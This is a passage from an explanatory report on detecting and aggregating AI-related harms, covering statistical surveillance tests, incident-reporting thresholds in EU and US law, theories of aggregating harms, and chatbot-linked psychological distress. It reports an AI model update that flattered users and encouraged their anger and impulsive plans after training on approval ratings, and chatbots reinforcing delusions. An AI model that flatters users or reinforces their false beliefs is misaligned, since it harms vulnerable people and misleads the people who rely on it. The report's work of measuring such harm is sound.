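Dai and colleagues tried their method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Research had since established that young men were most at risk. The researchers wanted to know how soon the test would have picked out young men from 29 groups defined by age and sex.

The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 between 22 February and 20 April 2021, after 34 to 111 myocarditis reports across all patients, depending on the version of the test and the value of β. The fastest version's guarantee against false alarms holds only approximately with so few reports. Flagging boys aged 12 to 17 took 241 to 612 reports, partly because the United States didn't authorise vaccination for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

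This result is impressive for so few reports, but Dai and colleagues already knew which illness to look at. In early 2021, an analyst would have had to pick out myocarditis from everything else people reported after vaccination. Dai and colleagues suggest that published case studies could have provided a hint. Without that hint, the analyst would have had to test many illnesses at once, with a stricter correction for multiple testing.

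### What the test assumes about reporting

A group can be overrepresented in reports because it suffers more harm or because its members are more likely to report it. Dai and colleagues show that if a group flagged at β files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average user, its risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25%, a group flagged at 1.75 has at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk.

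This can cancel out the result. Suppose release notes ask users of the new version to look out for problems, and those users become twice as likely to report each one. A flag at β = 2 would then show only that their risk is at least average. Collecting more reports would not help, because the analyst can't work out b from the reports alone.

In a simulation with US mortgage data, Dai and colleagues looked for groups in which lenders turned down financially healthy applicants unusually often. The results depended heavily on who complained. When the applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to complain, one version of the test flagged groups whose rate of such refusals averaged only 5% above normal. Making the test stricter by raising β isn't always practical. When every rejected applicant complained, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the betting test's average wait from 519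 reports to 9,977.

The test also requires the analyst to know each group's share of users, and its basic form assumes that the mix of reports stays stable. A newspaper story about one group's problems would change that mix.

### Testing sectors and model versions

The groups can also be batches of a product. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine to find out whether a factory made some of them badly. Versions of an AI model are a natural equivalent.

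But in the date example, all 40 organisations got the update at once. The new version then has 100% of the users and can't have more than 100% of the reports, so the test has nothing to compare. A developer could fix this by releasing each update to a tenth of its users first. That would also cut the extra errors from 4,000 a day to 400 during the test.

When the test compares sectors, it would find a fault that affects pharmacies more than banks, but it could miss one that affects every sector equally, which may be more serious. If the update makes errors five times as common in pharmacies, banks and benefit offices alike, each sector's share of the reports stays the same and the test flags none of them.

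A CUSUM on the total number of reports would detect that uniform rise. It would also go off if a newspaper story made customers everywhere more likely to complain, which would not affect the comparison of shares. A regulator with enough data should probably run both tests. If only the total rises, the cause could be a fault in every version, more use or more publicity. If one version's share rises too, the developer has good reason to examine that version.

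If two groups face the same increase in risk, the test will tend to flag the larger one first. A rural benefit office with a few hundred claimants might never produce enough reports to be flagged on its own.

### Borrowing phases from public health

Public health agencies seldom know exactly how many people are ill. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they sorted the situation into phases, such as acceleration and decline, and matched their measures to the phase. Abraham and colleagues tried the same with AI incidents, using six phases:

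- no known incidents
- rare incidents
- rapid expansion without effective controls
- "endemic" incidents, meaning persistently common ones, without effective controls
- endemic incidents under control
- rare incidents under control

They tested this on self-driving cars in California, where companies must report every collision within ten days and publish the distance they drive. They treated these official records as close to the truth and compared them with the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports. A set of rules assigned each month a phase based on the level of risk and whether it was rising, once using the database and once using the official records.

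The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper describes the comparison as covering 85 months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. A kappa this low would be a poor result over either period.

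The database had too few incidents. It contained between zero and four a month, and none in more than half of the months, while the official records had up to 22 collisions a month. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months didn't help much. Abraham and colleagues also looked for dates when the pattern changed. They found five in the official records and three in the database, and only two matched.

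The number of incidents also depends on how far the cars are driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. A real fall would mean the cars were getting safer as companies drove them more, but this one was small enough to be chance.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than simple statistics by reading the incident reports. From the incidents alone, they picked out June 2022, when the company Cruise had become a serious competitor in California, and October 2023, when Cruise had the accident that led to its withdrawal. The closest changes in the official records were in December 2021 and August 2023. This result is promising, but it is much weaker evidence than the evidence that simple statistics fail on this database. Abraham and colleagues did the reading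 themselves, years after the events, and no independent panel tried it.

### Forty-three months of raised risk

The same team studied 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025. No official record exists for these, so they estimated how widely people used deepfake software from the number of "stars" eight projects had received on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also adjusted for how often people searched for the word "deepfake".

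The adjusted risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the surge in the raw number of incidents. It then stayed 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline for 43 months. No month crossed the outbreak threshold of 2 standard deviations, so an alarm set at that threshold would have missed the rise.

A CUSUM could detect a rise this small, but if the months were independent, a CUSUM set to give a false alarm about every nine years would typically take a year and a half to do so. A rise that has lasted that long looks more like a permanent problem than an outbreak, and checking it against a tolerance fixed in advance may work better.

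The result didn't change much when Abraham and colleagues varied their settings, but they didn't try any measure of use other than GitHub stars. Stars show how many programmers liked a project, but not how many people make deepfakes with it. The choice of phase is also open to question. Their six-phase rules classed the 43 months as endemic and under control, but the paper's main text describes them as endemic without effective controls, because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. An official would respond very differently to those two labels.

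### The flattering update

Statistical methods can't detect a rise in a harm that nobody measures. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The new version also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results despite the testers' unease, and released the update.

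The A/B tests used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on those same ratings. People often like flattery, so both the training and the tests were likely to favor it. An alarm that counted thumbs-down ratings might have shown an improvement.

An A/B test could work very well for the date errors. In 100,000 tasks, the old version would make about 10 errors and the new one about 50. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but somebody would have to check the dates, because a customer who doesn't yet know that the prescription is a month late may well give the model a thumbs-up.

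OpenAI monitored use of the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday 28 April, three days after completing the release. Anthropic took much longer to find the bugs in Claude later that year, needing weeks. Flattery was probably easier to notice because users could see it in an ordinary conversation.

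OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns like those its testers raised, even when the metrics look good. This will delay some harmless updates, but that seems worthwhile when the delay is a few days and the alternative is learning of a problem from the public after release.

### Watching the model for changes

Outsiders can sometimes detect an update to a model without waiting for anyone to complain. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method in which a program sends a model the same short request every hour and records the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. If the model changes, these probabilities usually shift.

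The researchers monitored 189 points of access to models from ten providers for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 affected models that anyone can download, which users might reasonably expect to stay the same. They had no list of real changes to check against, so they counted only very large shifts, at least 12 standard deviations above the running average, and can't say how many smaller ones they missed.

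Most changes to a model are presumably harmless or improvements, so a regulator shouldn't treat every one as a warning. The date of a change is still useful, because if complaints about late prescriptions start to climb in the following week, the regulator has reason to suspect the change and can ask the developer what the change did. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and it can't detect a fault that was there from the start.

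### Japan's surge in data breaches

In October 2026, company reports to Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission about unauthorised access to personal data rose so clearly that no formula was needed to detect the increase. The figures are from the commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent trends in leaks from such access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
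|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the rate in spring. A simple alarm set three standard deviations above the April-to-June average might have gone off as early as July. That average was 171 a month, which puts the threshold at about 211, and July's count was just above it. But three months is a very short baseline, and the threshold rests on the assumption that breaches happen independently, so a sceptic in July could reasonably have called the rise noise.

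*Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the news site Nippon.com, reports that attackers are thought to have used AI tools in many of the breaches. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office also thinks attackers may have used AI to study targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity (2026), a Japanese security news site. Neither account links the breaches to a particular model. The attackers could have used a dozen different models, and some may have used no AI.

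Report counts can also overstate the number of attacks. The commission notes that when a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same breach. One attack on a cloud provider can also affect many of its customers. On 13 November, for example, attackers got into KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, and the resulting breaches affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies filed a report, that attack would produce more reports than the commission had received from April to mid-October. These breaches came through a shared supplier rather than a shared AI model.

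Publicity may have added to the total. The commission issued a public warning about large leaks on 7 October, in the middle of the 16 days. Some companies probably checked their systems because of it and found breaches they would otherwise have found later or never. But the figures leave out most financial and telecoms firms, which report through other authorities, so the true number could be higher.

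Comparing how common a service is among breached companies and among all companies could help investigators find a supplier like Plaid. If 5% of Japanese companies used a service and 30% of those with breaches did, investigators would have reason to examine that service. The same comparison wouldn't work for the attackers' AI models, because a breached company rarely knows which model the attacker used, and nobody knows what share of all attackers use each one. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer, even the model's developer has no record of the attack.

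The Japanese government responded without waiting to find out which model was involved. On 30 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara promised a package of emergency countermeasures (Xinhua, 2026). Companies can fix weak passwords and out-of-date software without knowing which model found them.

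## Rules that add small incidents together

Even when complaints are clearly rising, a regulator needs a cumulative threshold to judge whether the harm is large enough to act on. A cumulative threshold is a limit on the combined harm of related incidents over a set period. California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, and the EU AI Act sets no limit on combined harm. But lawmakers and regulators have set such thresholds for banks, cloud services, medical devices, consumer products and telephone networks, and the differences between them show what anyone writing one for AI would have to decide.

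### How DORA adds up incidents

DORA requires financial firms in the EU to report "major" technology incidents to their regulators. The rule for smaller ones is in Article 8(2) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). Several incidents count as one major incident if:

- they have occurred at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
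- together they meet the test for a major incident

All of these conditions have to hold, though some summaries present them as alternatives. If any one were enough, any two glitches in the same half-year would be a major incident, even if they were unrelated.

An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either passes at least two of a set of thresholds or involves a break-in by hackers that could cause data losses. The critical-service condition is easy to meet. The European Banking Authority (EBA) said in an official answer that an impact on any one of the components listed in the regulation is enough, and one of these is a financial service that needs authorisation. Most of what a bank does for its customers would qualify.

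The word "apparent" means a firm doesn't have to prove what caused a set of errors before adding them up. It has to check for recurring incidents once a month. Microenterprises are exempt, as are some other small firms, such as small investment firms with few links to the rest of the financial system.

*Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2023), by the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets (the ESAs), originally proposed a different rule. It would have combined incidents only if they occurred within a three-month window and had the same apparent cause and a similar nature and impact. The ESAs argued that repeated small failures with one cause are a sign of weaknesses in how a firm manages its technology. They knew that firms would need systems or staff to track these failures, and might report too many. But DORA already requires firms to log and classify their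 incidents, so the ESAs expected little extra work.

The final version is narrower in that it exempts the small firms, raises the threshold for affected clients from 50,000 to 100,000, and requires every major incident to involve a critical service. These changes fit the Commission's stated aim of not placing a disproportionate burden on smaller firms. But the final rule is also broader, because the window is six months and the incidents no longer need a similar nature and impact. Dropping the similarity requirement would help with the date errors, since a late payment and a rejected insurance claim don't look much alike, even if the same update caused both.

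### One firm or forty

Suppose DORA covered all 40 organisations in the date example, not only the banks. Suppose also that each organisation has 200,000 clients, that each extra error affects a different client, and that every task counts as a transaction. After 30 days the update would have affected 120,000 clients, above the 100,000 threshold, but each organisation counts only its own clients.

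| Threshold | One organisation after 30 days | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of clients | 3,000 of 200,000 (1.5%) | No |
| More than 100,000 clients | 3,000 | No |
| More than 10% of a day's transactions | 3,000, against 250,000 a day (1.2%) | No |
| Longer than 24 hours | 30 days | Yes |
| Costs to the firm above €100,000 | €150,000 if it refunds its clients, otherwise perhaps nothing | Depends |
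| Damage to reputation | Repeated complaints from different clients | Depends |
| Impact in two or more member states | Unknown | Depends |

Each organisation passes the 24-hour threshold, so it needs to pass only one more before it has to report. But none of the 40 has to report anything if the clients bear the losses, live in one country and complain in ways that nobody recognises as a pattern, and if the wrong dates don't stop the organisation from meeting its own legal duties.

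If a single bank had all 120,000 affected clients, it would pass both the client threshold and the 24-hour threshold, and would have to report. If two very large banks had 60,000 each, neither might have to report. The total harm and its cause would be the same, but each bank would count only its own clients.

This problem affects only absolute thresholds. If the update affects 1.5% of clients at every organisation, it also affects 1.5% of clients overall, so a 10% threshold isn't met at either level. The Commission added the absolute threshold mainly for large firms, where a small percentage of clients can be a great many people. The same concern arises when many firms share a model, but the threshold doesn't apply to them as a group.

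The cost threshold covers what the firm loses, including compensation to customers, but not what the customers lose. A bank that refunded every €50 penalty fee would spend €5,000 a day and pass €100,000 on day 21. A bank that refused all refunds might never pass it, although its customers would be worse off.

In practice, the complaints might well be enough to require a report. The regulation treats "repetitive complaints from different clients" about a client-facing service as damage to reputation, and 3,000 people each spending an hour on the phone would surely produce some. So the bank would probably have to report, even with only 3,000 affected clients, though it would not know there was anything to report unless it connected the calls instead of blaming each error on a typing mistake.

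Even if 40 firms each reported 3,000 affected clients, somebody else would have to add up the total. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) lets a supplier file one combined report for all the firms that its failure affected, but only if each firm has already classed the incident as major, all of them have the same supervisor in the same member state, and that supervisor allows combined reports. The largest banks can't use it. The combined report therefore saves paperwork but doesn't help firms reach the threshold for a major incident.

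The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers the first year of reporting, with 3,383 major incidents, 29% of which came from a failure at a third party, such as a supplier. The ESAs explain that many small banks share the same systems, so one failure can produce dozens of reports. A milder failure that left every bank just below the threshold would produce none. Monthly totals jumped in February, when a storage fault took the euro area's main payment system offline for about ten hours, and in April, when Spain and Portugal lost power. Both events were obvious without the incident reports.

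Almost 60% of the major incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none at all, although the ESAs warn of some problems with the quality of the client data. An organisation with 3,000 affected clients would therefore have had more than was typical. The reporting form also has fields for whether a major incident consists of smaller recurring ones, and how many there were. The ESAs' report gives no total for these, so it is unclear how often Article 8(2) has led firms to report incidents they wouldn't otherwise have reported.

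### Cloud services and medical devices

A similar rule applies to digital companies under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, these companies include cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. The rule has the same six-month window as DORA and the same condition about the apparent root cause, but only financial losses count towards the total. It appears in Article 4 of Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which Springlex's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024) reproduces.

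The incidents together must cause, or be capable of causing, a direct financial loss to the company itself of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, according to the copy in Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*. Suppose the developer in the date example counted as a cloud provider, which would depend on how it sells the model. If it refunded everyone's losses, it would spend €200,000 a day and pass €500,000 on day 3. If it refunded nothing, the €6 million that customers lost would not count toward the total.

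This rule could work better than DORA's for a shared model, because one company's losses might reflect errors at all 40 organisations. But a financial total is reliable only if the underlying figures are accurate. The ESAs noted in their 2023 draft that firms had almost never used the equivalent test in earlier payment rules and generally thought it too complex. In DORA's first year, firms recorded no costs for almost 40% of major incidents and left the field blank for another 15%.

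Article 88 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, as adopted in 2017, requires medical device manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents. The increase must also be one that could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and that has led or may lead to unacceptable risks to people's health or safety. This rule, called trend reporting, sets no fixed total. Of the rules compared here, it is the closest to the kind of rule needed for the date errors, because no single incident has to be serious and the manufacturer looks at the device wherever people use it. Harm spread thinly over 40 hospitals therefore still counts.

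Statistical significance would be a poor test by itself for a popular AI model, because with so much data nearly every update would produce a significant change in something. A jump from 1,000 to 5,000 errors a day would be significant within about an hour. But if errors are independent, their daily count normally varies by only about 32, so a day with 1,100 errors would also stand out clearly, and almost nobody would want a report about 100 extra errors in 10 million tasks. The decision to report would therefore depend mostly on the judgement about benefits and risks, which is much harder to write as a formula.

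The manufacturer must also compare the new rate with a baseline, which is the foreseeable rate for that device or group of devices, according to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*. A manufacturer that predicts many minor faults will have fewer unexpected increases to report later, so a regulator that applied this rule to AI would want to check the prediction before the model was released.

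### Three lawsuits and 900,000 minutes

US product safety law uses a much smaller number. Under section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when, within the same two-year period, three lawsuits over the same product model end in a settlement involving the manufacturer or a judgment for the person suing. Each lawsuit must concern a death or a grievous injury, such as an amputation or severe burns.

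None of the €50 losses would count under this rule, however many there were. Even one amputation is bad enough for a regulator to want to know about it. The threshold is three because a single accident could be the user's fault or bad luck, while three with the same model suggest that something is wrong with the product. So a threshold can be set to measure harm or to provide evidence of a common cause, and a number that suits one purpose may be wrong for the other.

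Lawsuits are easy to count and hard to dispute, but they are slow. A patient who ended up in hospital because of a late prescription would have to find out that a faulty update caused the delay, sue, and wait years for a result. Nobody would detect the fault this way while the update was still in use.

Under rules that the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), adopted in 2004, phone companies have to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 "user-minutes", the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. An outage that affects 30,000 people for 30 minutes just meets the threshold, as does one that affects 1,000 people for 15 hours.

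Under this test, a company wouldn't have to report an outage that affected a million people for 29 minutes, because it lasted less than 30 minutes, even though it would total 29 million user-minutes, 32 times the threshold. The 30-minute minimum spares companies from reporting every brief interruption, but it also means that some very large ones go unreported.

The unit would suit the date errors quite well, although they are not an outage. Each error takes up about an hour of somebody's time, so the update uses up 240,000 minutes a day across the 40 organisations and would pass 900,000 on day 4. A single organisation would take 150 days to reach that total. Counting time would also include the 120,000 hours that people lost on the phone, which the severity scale has no category for.

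### The parts of a cumulative threshold

These rules make different choices about the same few things.

| Rule | Where the sum is taken | What links the incidents | Period | What is added | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | One financial firm | Same apparent root cause | Six months | Clients, transactions, costs and other effects | None |
| NIS2 | One digital company | Same apparent root cause | Six months | The company's financial losses | None |
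| EU medical devices | One device or group of devices | Same device or group | Set by the manufacturer | Frequency and severity of incidents | None fixed |
| US product safety | One model of a product | Same model | Two years | Lawsuits settled or won | Death or grievous injury |
| US telecoms | One outage | Same outage | Length of the outage | Users × minutes | 30 minutes |

A rule for a shared AI model would have to add up incidents per model, since the model is what the 40 organisations have in common. But if the rule used DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients, the model in the example could pass it without any new fault. The model made 1,000 errors a day before the update, so if each affected a different person, it would pass the threshold on day 101. A regulator could subtract this baseline, in which case the update would pass the threshold on day 26, or it could set a higher threshold.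 Otherwise, it would get a report about every popular model and would probably start ignoring them.

Someone would also have to collect the numbers, because the developer rarely hears about the harm and each deployer knows only its own share. With fairly little effort, each deployer could send a regulator a monthly count of suspected errors for each model it uses, even when the count is far below any threshold. In the date example, the regulator would receive 40 numbers a month. Finance already has part of what this would need, since DORA has a central register of firms' contracts with technology suppliers. The ESAs plan to use the register together with reports of major incidents to identify failures that start at critical suppliers, but this would still miss errors that stayed below the threshold at every firm.

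The causal link that a rule requires between incidents can be too strict or too loose. If a rule required proof of the root cause, nobody could add up the date errors until the investigation was nearly over. If it required only that the incidents involved the same model, as the product safety rule does, one total would include misread dates, rude replies and bad translations. "Same apparent root cause" is a sensible compromise, although it lets the organisation that has to report decide whether the causes match. A bank that would rather not report can describe its errors in enough detail to make each one look different.

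The length of the period matters more than it seems to. Suppose a fault causes a steady harm of h a day, and a rule adds up the harm over the last W days. The total stops growing after W days, so it passes the threshold T only if

h × W > T

With a threshold of €1 million, a 30-day window catches any fault that costs more than about €33,000 a day, and a six-month window catches any that costs more than about €5,500 a day. The date errors cost the 40 organisations a total of €200,000 a day, which would exceed the threshold under either window. A single organisation loses €5,000 a day, which would not exceed it under either, even though the loss would reach €1.8 million within a year. The choice of period therefore also sets a daily rate of harm that can continue indefinitely without triggering the rule. That rate would be higher under the 30- to 90-day windows that Gomez and colleagues propose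 for linking incidents, if a regulator used them this way, than under DORA's six months.

DORA's final wording doesn't make clear how far back a firm should count. The draft said that firms should add up the incidents of the preceding three months. The final text says only that the incidents must have occurred at least twice within six months, which could mean that a firm should keep adding for as long as they continue. If 100 clients were affected each day, a firm that counted only the last six months would never get beyond about 18,000, while one that counted from the start would pass 100,000 after nearly three years.

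Fixed periods have a different weakness because they can separate incidents that happen close together. The two-year periods in the US product safety law start on 1 January of every odd year. If two lawsuits over a ladder end in December 2026 and a third ends in January 2027, the manufacturer doesn't have to report them under this rule. A rolling two-year period would count all three together.

The remaining choices are the weights, which determine how much each harm adds to the total, and the floor, a level below which a harm adds nothing. Even simple rules contain weights. The FCC counts user-minutes, so it treats an hour without a phone as equally bad for a teenager and for someone who needs an ambulance, though it has separate rules for emergency calls. DORA counts clients, so it gives a person who lost €50 the same weight as one who lost €5,000. Choosing better weights and deciding whether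 to have a floor both depend partly on a question that moral philosophers have argued about for decades.

### Can many minor harms outweigh a grave one?

Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that many small harms can together outweigh a large one. The paper is best known for claiming that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to spare enough other people an hour of mild headache. Norcross pointed out that societies already make trades of this kind, though few people find the claim easy to accept. A lower national speed limit would save lives every year, but people accept the deaths that come with a higher one, largely because it saves a great many drivers a little time each.

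Another argument proceeds by small steps. One death seems less bad than many people losing both legs, which seems less bad than many more people losing one leg, and so on down through broken fingers to headaches. Anyone who accepts every step, and that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, has to conclude that enough headaches are worse than a death.

T. M. Scanlon defended the opposite view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought we should do it no matter how many people are watching, because each viewer can object only to their own small loss, and no viewer's loss comes close to Jones's. The FCC's method would count 15 million lost user-minutes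 for a million viewers, but for Scanlon that total doesn't count against the rescue, because no one person suffers it.

On this view, the speed limit argument compares two different things. Almost everyone who runs a small risk from faster roads also benefits from them, and nobody knows in advance who will die. Jones is a particular person who is in agony now and gets nothing in return. This is a good reply, but it helps less with AI errors, which fall somewhere between the two cases. Most bank customers benefit a little from cheap automated services and run a small risk of being given a wrong date. But once the update is out, somebody who can't get their tablets is much more like Jones.

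Alex Voorhoeve proposed an intermediate view in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Smaller harms can add up against a larger one, but only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. A smaller harm is relevant if a person facing it could permissibly protect themselves from it instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. It would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. It may be permissible to save your own leg instead of a stranger's life, so enough lost legs could outweigh a death.

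Their views lead to different rules, though none of the three was writing about incident reports. Suppose the date errors will put four more patients in hospital unless somebody traces their prescriptions, leave 2,000 benefit claimants short of food for a week, and cost 100,000 bank customers €50 each. The government has one spare team, with time to help only one group.

Norcross's rule would give a weight to every harm, however small. If the weights valued avoiding a hospital stay at €50,000, the harm to the four patients would total €200,000 and the harm to the bank customers €5 million, so the team would work on refunds. Scanlon's rule would start with whoever faces the gravest harm, so the team would help the patients. The number of people affected would matter only when comparing harms of similar seriousness. Scanlon's rule resembles the highest-grade rule of Gomez and colleagues, which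 ranks any number of minor harms below one severe harm.

Under Voorhoeve's rule, the smallest harm that counts would depend on the graver harms competing with it. Nobody should let a stranger go to hospital to avoid a €50 fee, so the bank customers' fees wouldn't count against the patients' harm. But someone might be allowed to protect themselves from a week without enough food, so the claimants' harm would probably count, and 2,000 claimants could well outweigh four patients. If the patients and claimants had already got help, the rule would count the fees in full, because no graver harm would compete with them. The FCC's minimum, by contrast, is fixed at 30 minutes.

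The moving floor seems closest to what most people would do, but it would work badly as a threshold for reporting. Suppose the fees have pushed the total over the limit, and then the first hospital case is reported. The fees would no longer count, and the total might fall back below the limit even though the known harm had grown. An official would also need to know the gravest harm before deciding which reports to count, and that harm is often discovered last.

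The dispute is about whom to help when not everyone can be helped, and reporting to a regulator rarely requires that choice. Telling a regulator about 100,000 penalty fees takes very little from patients in hospital, and may help to find those patients if the same update caused both harms. Even someone who agrees with Scanlon about Jones can therefore support a reporting rule with no floor. A floor matters when the response uses something scarce, such as emergency staff or a minister's attention, because Norcross's rule could then do real damage.

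All three views do allow harms to the same person to add up, which is a problem for any floor that applies to each incident instead of each person. Suppose a regulator ignores losses under €100, and one claimant loses €50 at the bank, €50 at the pharmacy and €50 at the benefit office. Each organisation would correctly leave out its €50, so the total would include none of the claimant's €150 loss.

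## Harms that continue without a starting event

Adding up incidents requires a starting day. For the misread dates, the count runs from the day of the update until the developer withdraws the update. But the model was already making 1,000 errors a day before the update. At €50 each, those errors cost about €18 million a year, and they have no first day and no single repair that would end them.

Gomez and colleagues define a standing condition as an ongoing, low-severity harm across a large population, with no clear start, no end point and no single incident to isolate. A standing condition differs from what the OECD calls a hazard because the harm is already happening. Their examples are psychological harm from chatbots, manipulation that builds up over time, and the gradual erosion of reliable information.

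### Always on or never on

Most response plans start when somebody finds enough harm. In the flowchart that Gomez and colleagues tested, another condition is whether the harm crosses borders. People use chatbots in nearly every country, so psychological harm from chatbots always meets that condition. An international body that treated this as a trigger would have to escalate the same problem every day, and would soon start ignoring the trigger. If it switched the trigger off for this kind of harm, it could fail to notice the harm doubling.

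Even one person's case may have no obvious beginning. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and notes that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from users and people close to them, and the median length of use was 12 months among the 64 accounts that gave one. Anyone filing an incident report on such a case would have to choose a start date more or less arbitrarily.

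"Low-severity" describes the typical case at best. Four of the 185 accounts mentioned a death by suicide.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column below assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive gave that month.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
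|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages includes implicit ones.

In later work, Gomez and colleagues apply the 0.07%, or around 500,000 people, to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts together, although it covers only psychosis and mania. Adding the three shares would also be wrong, because some users show more than one kind of distress. The total could be from 1.2 million to nearly 3 million people a week, depending on how much the groups overlap.

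Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is 0.02%, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 180 people correctly and 500 wrongly. The total of 680, or 0.068%, is almost exactly the published figure and more than three times the true one. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch real cases, and that small changes in method can change the results a lot. The detector also can't find people who never mention their distress.

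### Whether the chatbot caused the distress

OpenAI's figures can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. They would include people who were ill long before using it, and people it helped. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report having seriously thought about suicide in the past year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many such people whatever it does. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it.

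In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They identified 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have made their psychosis worse. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

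Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. Bergson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be especially risky early in the illness. But doctors may ask new patients more questions about what they have been doing, which would produce the same pattern.

Bergson and colleagues write that their rate, 0.013%, converges with OpenAI's estimates. The figures are hard to compare because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in one week. Their rate also depends on hospital staff recording that a patient used a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, a Danish review of nearly 54,000 patients' records had the same limitation, even though its researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings.

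*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could at least show whether the symptoms or the conversations came first.

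A regulator can measure how a model responds to people in distress without waiting to learn what caused the distress. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to a 65% drop in the share of replies that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and a drop of about 80% in those about emotional reliance. These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. A regulator would need to know whether, for example, a 65% cut took the failure rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

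### A million and a half conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind of harm, which they call disempowerment. A conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's mistaken belief that the neighbours are spying on them, or write every message the user sends to a romantic partner.

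The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, took 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. This let them study private conversations without reading them all.

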